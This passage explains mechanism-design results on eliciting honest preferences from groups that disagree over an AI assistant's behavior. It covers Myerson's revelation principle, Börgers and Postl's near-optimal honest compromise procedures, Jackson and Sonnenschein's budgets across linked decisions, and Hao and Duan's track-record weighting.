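Roger Myerson showed in 1979, in "Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem", that a mediator loses nothing by considering only procedures that ask groups for their preferences and make honest answers an equilibrium. For any other procedure, the mediator can ask the groups for their preferences and act for each group as it would have acted in equilibrium, which makes honesty an equilibrium. Myerson proposed choosing among the honest procedures by applying a version of the Nash rule to the expected payoffs they can deliver.

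Börgers and Postl worked out what this means in the three-option example when each group's value for the compromise is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The total payoff is largest if the mediator picks the compromise whenever the two values add up to more than 1. If both groups were honest, this rule would give each an average payoff of 0.583, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss.

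No procedure can achieve this exactly. Suppose A values the compromise at 0.3 and B values it at 0.4, so the mediator should pick one of the favorites. To keep A honest whatever B reports, the mediator would have to pick A's favorite with probability 0.6, which is 1 minus B's value. With a lower probability, A would sometimes gain by overstating the compromise's value, and with a higher one by understating it. By the same reasoning, B's favorite needs a probability of 0.7. These probabilities add up to 1.3, which is impossible, and their sum exceeds 1 whenever the mediator should reject the compromise. Börgers and Postl prove that procedures still fall short when honesty is required only on average.

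But the best honest procedure comes close to the ideal. In the calculations, it differs only by rejecting the compromise when either group values it below about 0.08. The loss is about 0.015% of the total payoff, and it stayed below 0.025% under all 100 assumptions tested about how the values are distributed. A group that reports a low value for the compromise gets it less often and gets its own favorite somewhat more often, in proportions such that a group gains nothing by exaggerating.

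The right to walk away makes a bigger difference. If each group could insist on a coin toss between the favorites, the mediator could pick the compromise only when the values add up to at least 1.25, and the loss would rise to 2.23%.

These results are much more encouraging than the theorems about strategyproof rules, but they require everybody to know how both groups rank the policies and how likely each value is. The mediator needs those likelihoods to set the odds, and Börgers and Postl found no simple pattern in the odds for the two favorites. It would be hard to explain such a procedure to the groups, let alone persuade them that honesty is best.

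### Budgets and track records

Because an assistant's behavior involves many decisions, a mediator can encourage honest reports by limiting how often each group can make each kind of claim. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed such limits in "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions" (2007).

Suppose groups A and B disagree on 100 topics, and each topic has a possible compromise. Each group values its own favorite at 1, the other group's favorite at 0, and the compromise at 0.7 on a random half of the topics and 0.2 on the rest. If both groups call the compromise good, the mediator picks it. If only one calls it poor, that group gets its favorite, and if both do, a coin flip decides between their favorites. If B is honest, A averages 0.55 per topic by being honest and 0.75 by calling every compromise poor. If both groups called every compromise poor, each would average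 only 0.5.

Now the mediator requires each group to call exactly 50 compromises good. Calling a compromise poor is still worth 0.75 to A on average, whether or not the label is true. But A has to call the other 50 good, which is worth 0.35 where that is true and 0.1 where it is false. A therefore does best by using its "poor" labels where they are true. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of independent decisions grows, the loss caused by private information becomes negligible.

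The budget has to match how often each group actually dislikes the compromise. If the budget is 50 topics and A dislikes the compromise on 70, A has to lie about 20 of them. A group's preferences on different topics must also be unrelated, which is doubtful for an assistant, since a group that wants direct answers about medication probably wants them about diet too. Still, a developer could try a simple version by giving every labeler the same limited number of "strongly prefer" marks.

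A mediator can also let groups earn influence over time, as Hao and Duan's method does for workers whose traffic reports prove accurate. All workers start with equal weight, and a worker who exaggerates to sway one result loses influence over later ones. The platform can check reports later against evidence, which in California comes from nearly 40,000 detectors in the road, and the method tolerates some errors in that evidence.

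Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check, and neither do questions of value. In a dispute over medical answers, a mediator could use track records only for factual matters, such as how often patients misunderstand a direct answer. If it scored groups on questions of value by how closely they matched the majority, they would gain influence by predicting the majority's view instead of reporting their own.
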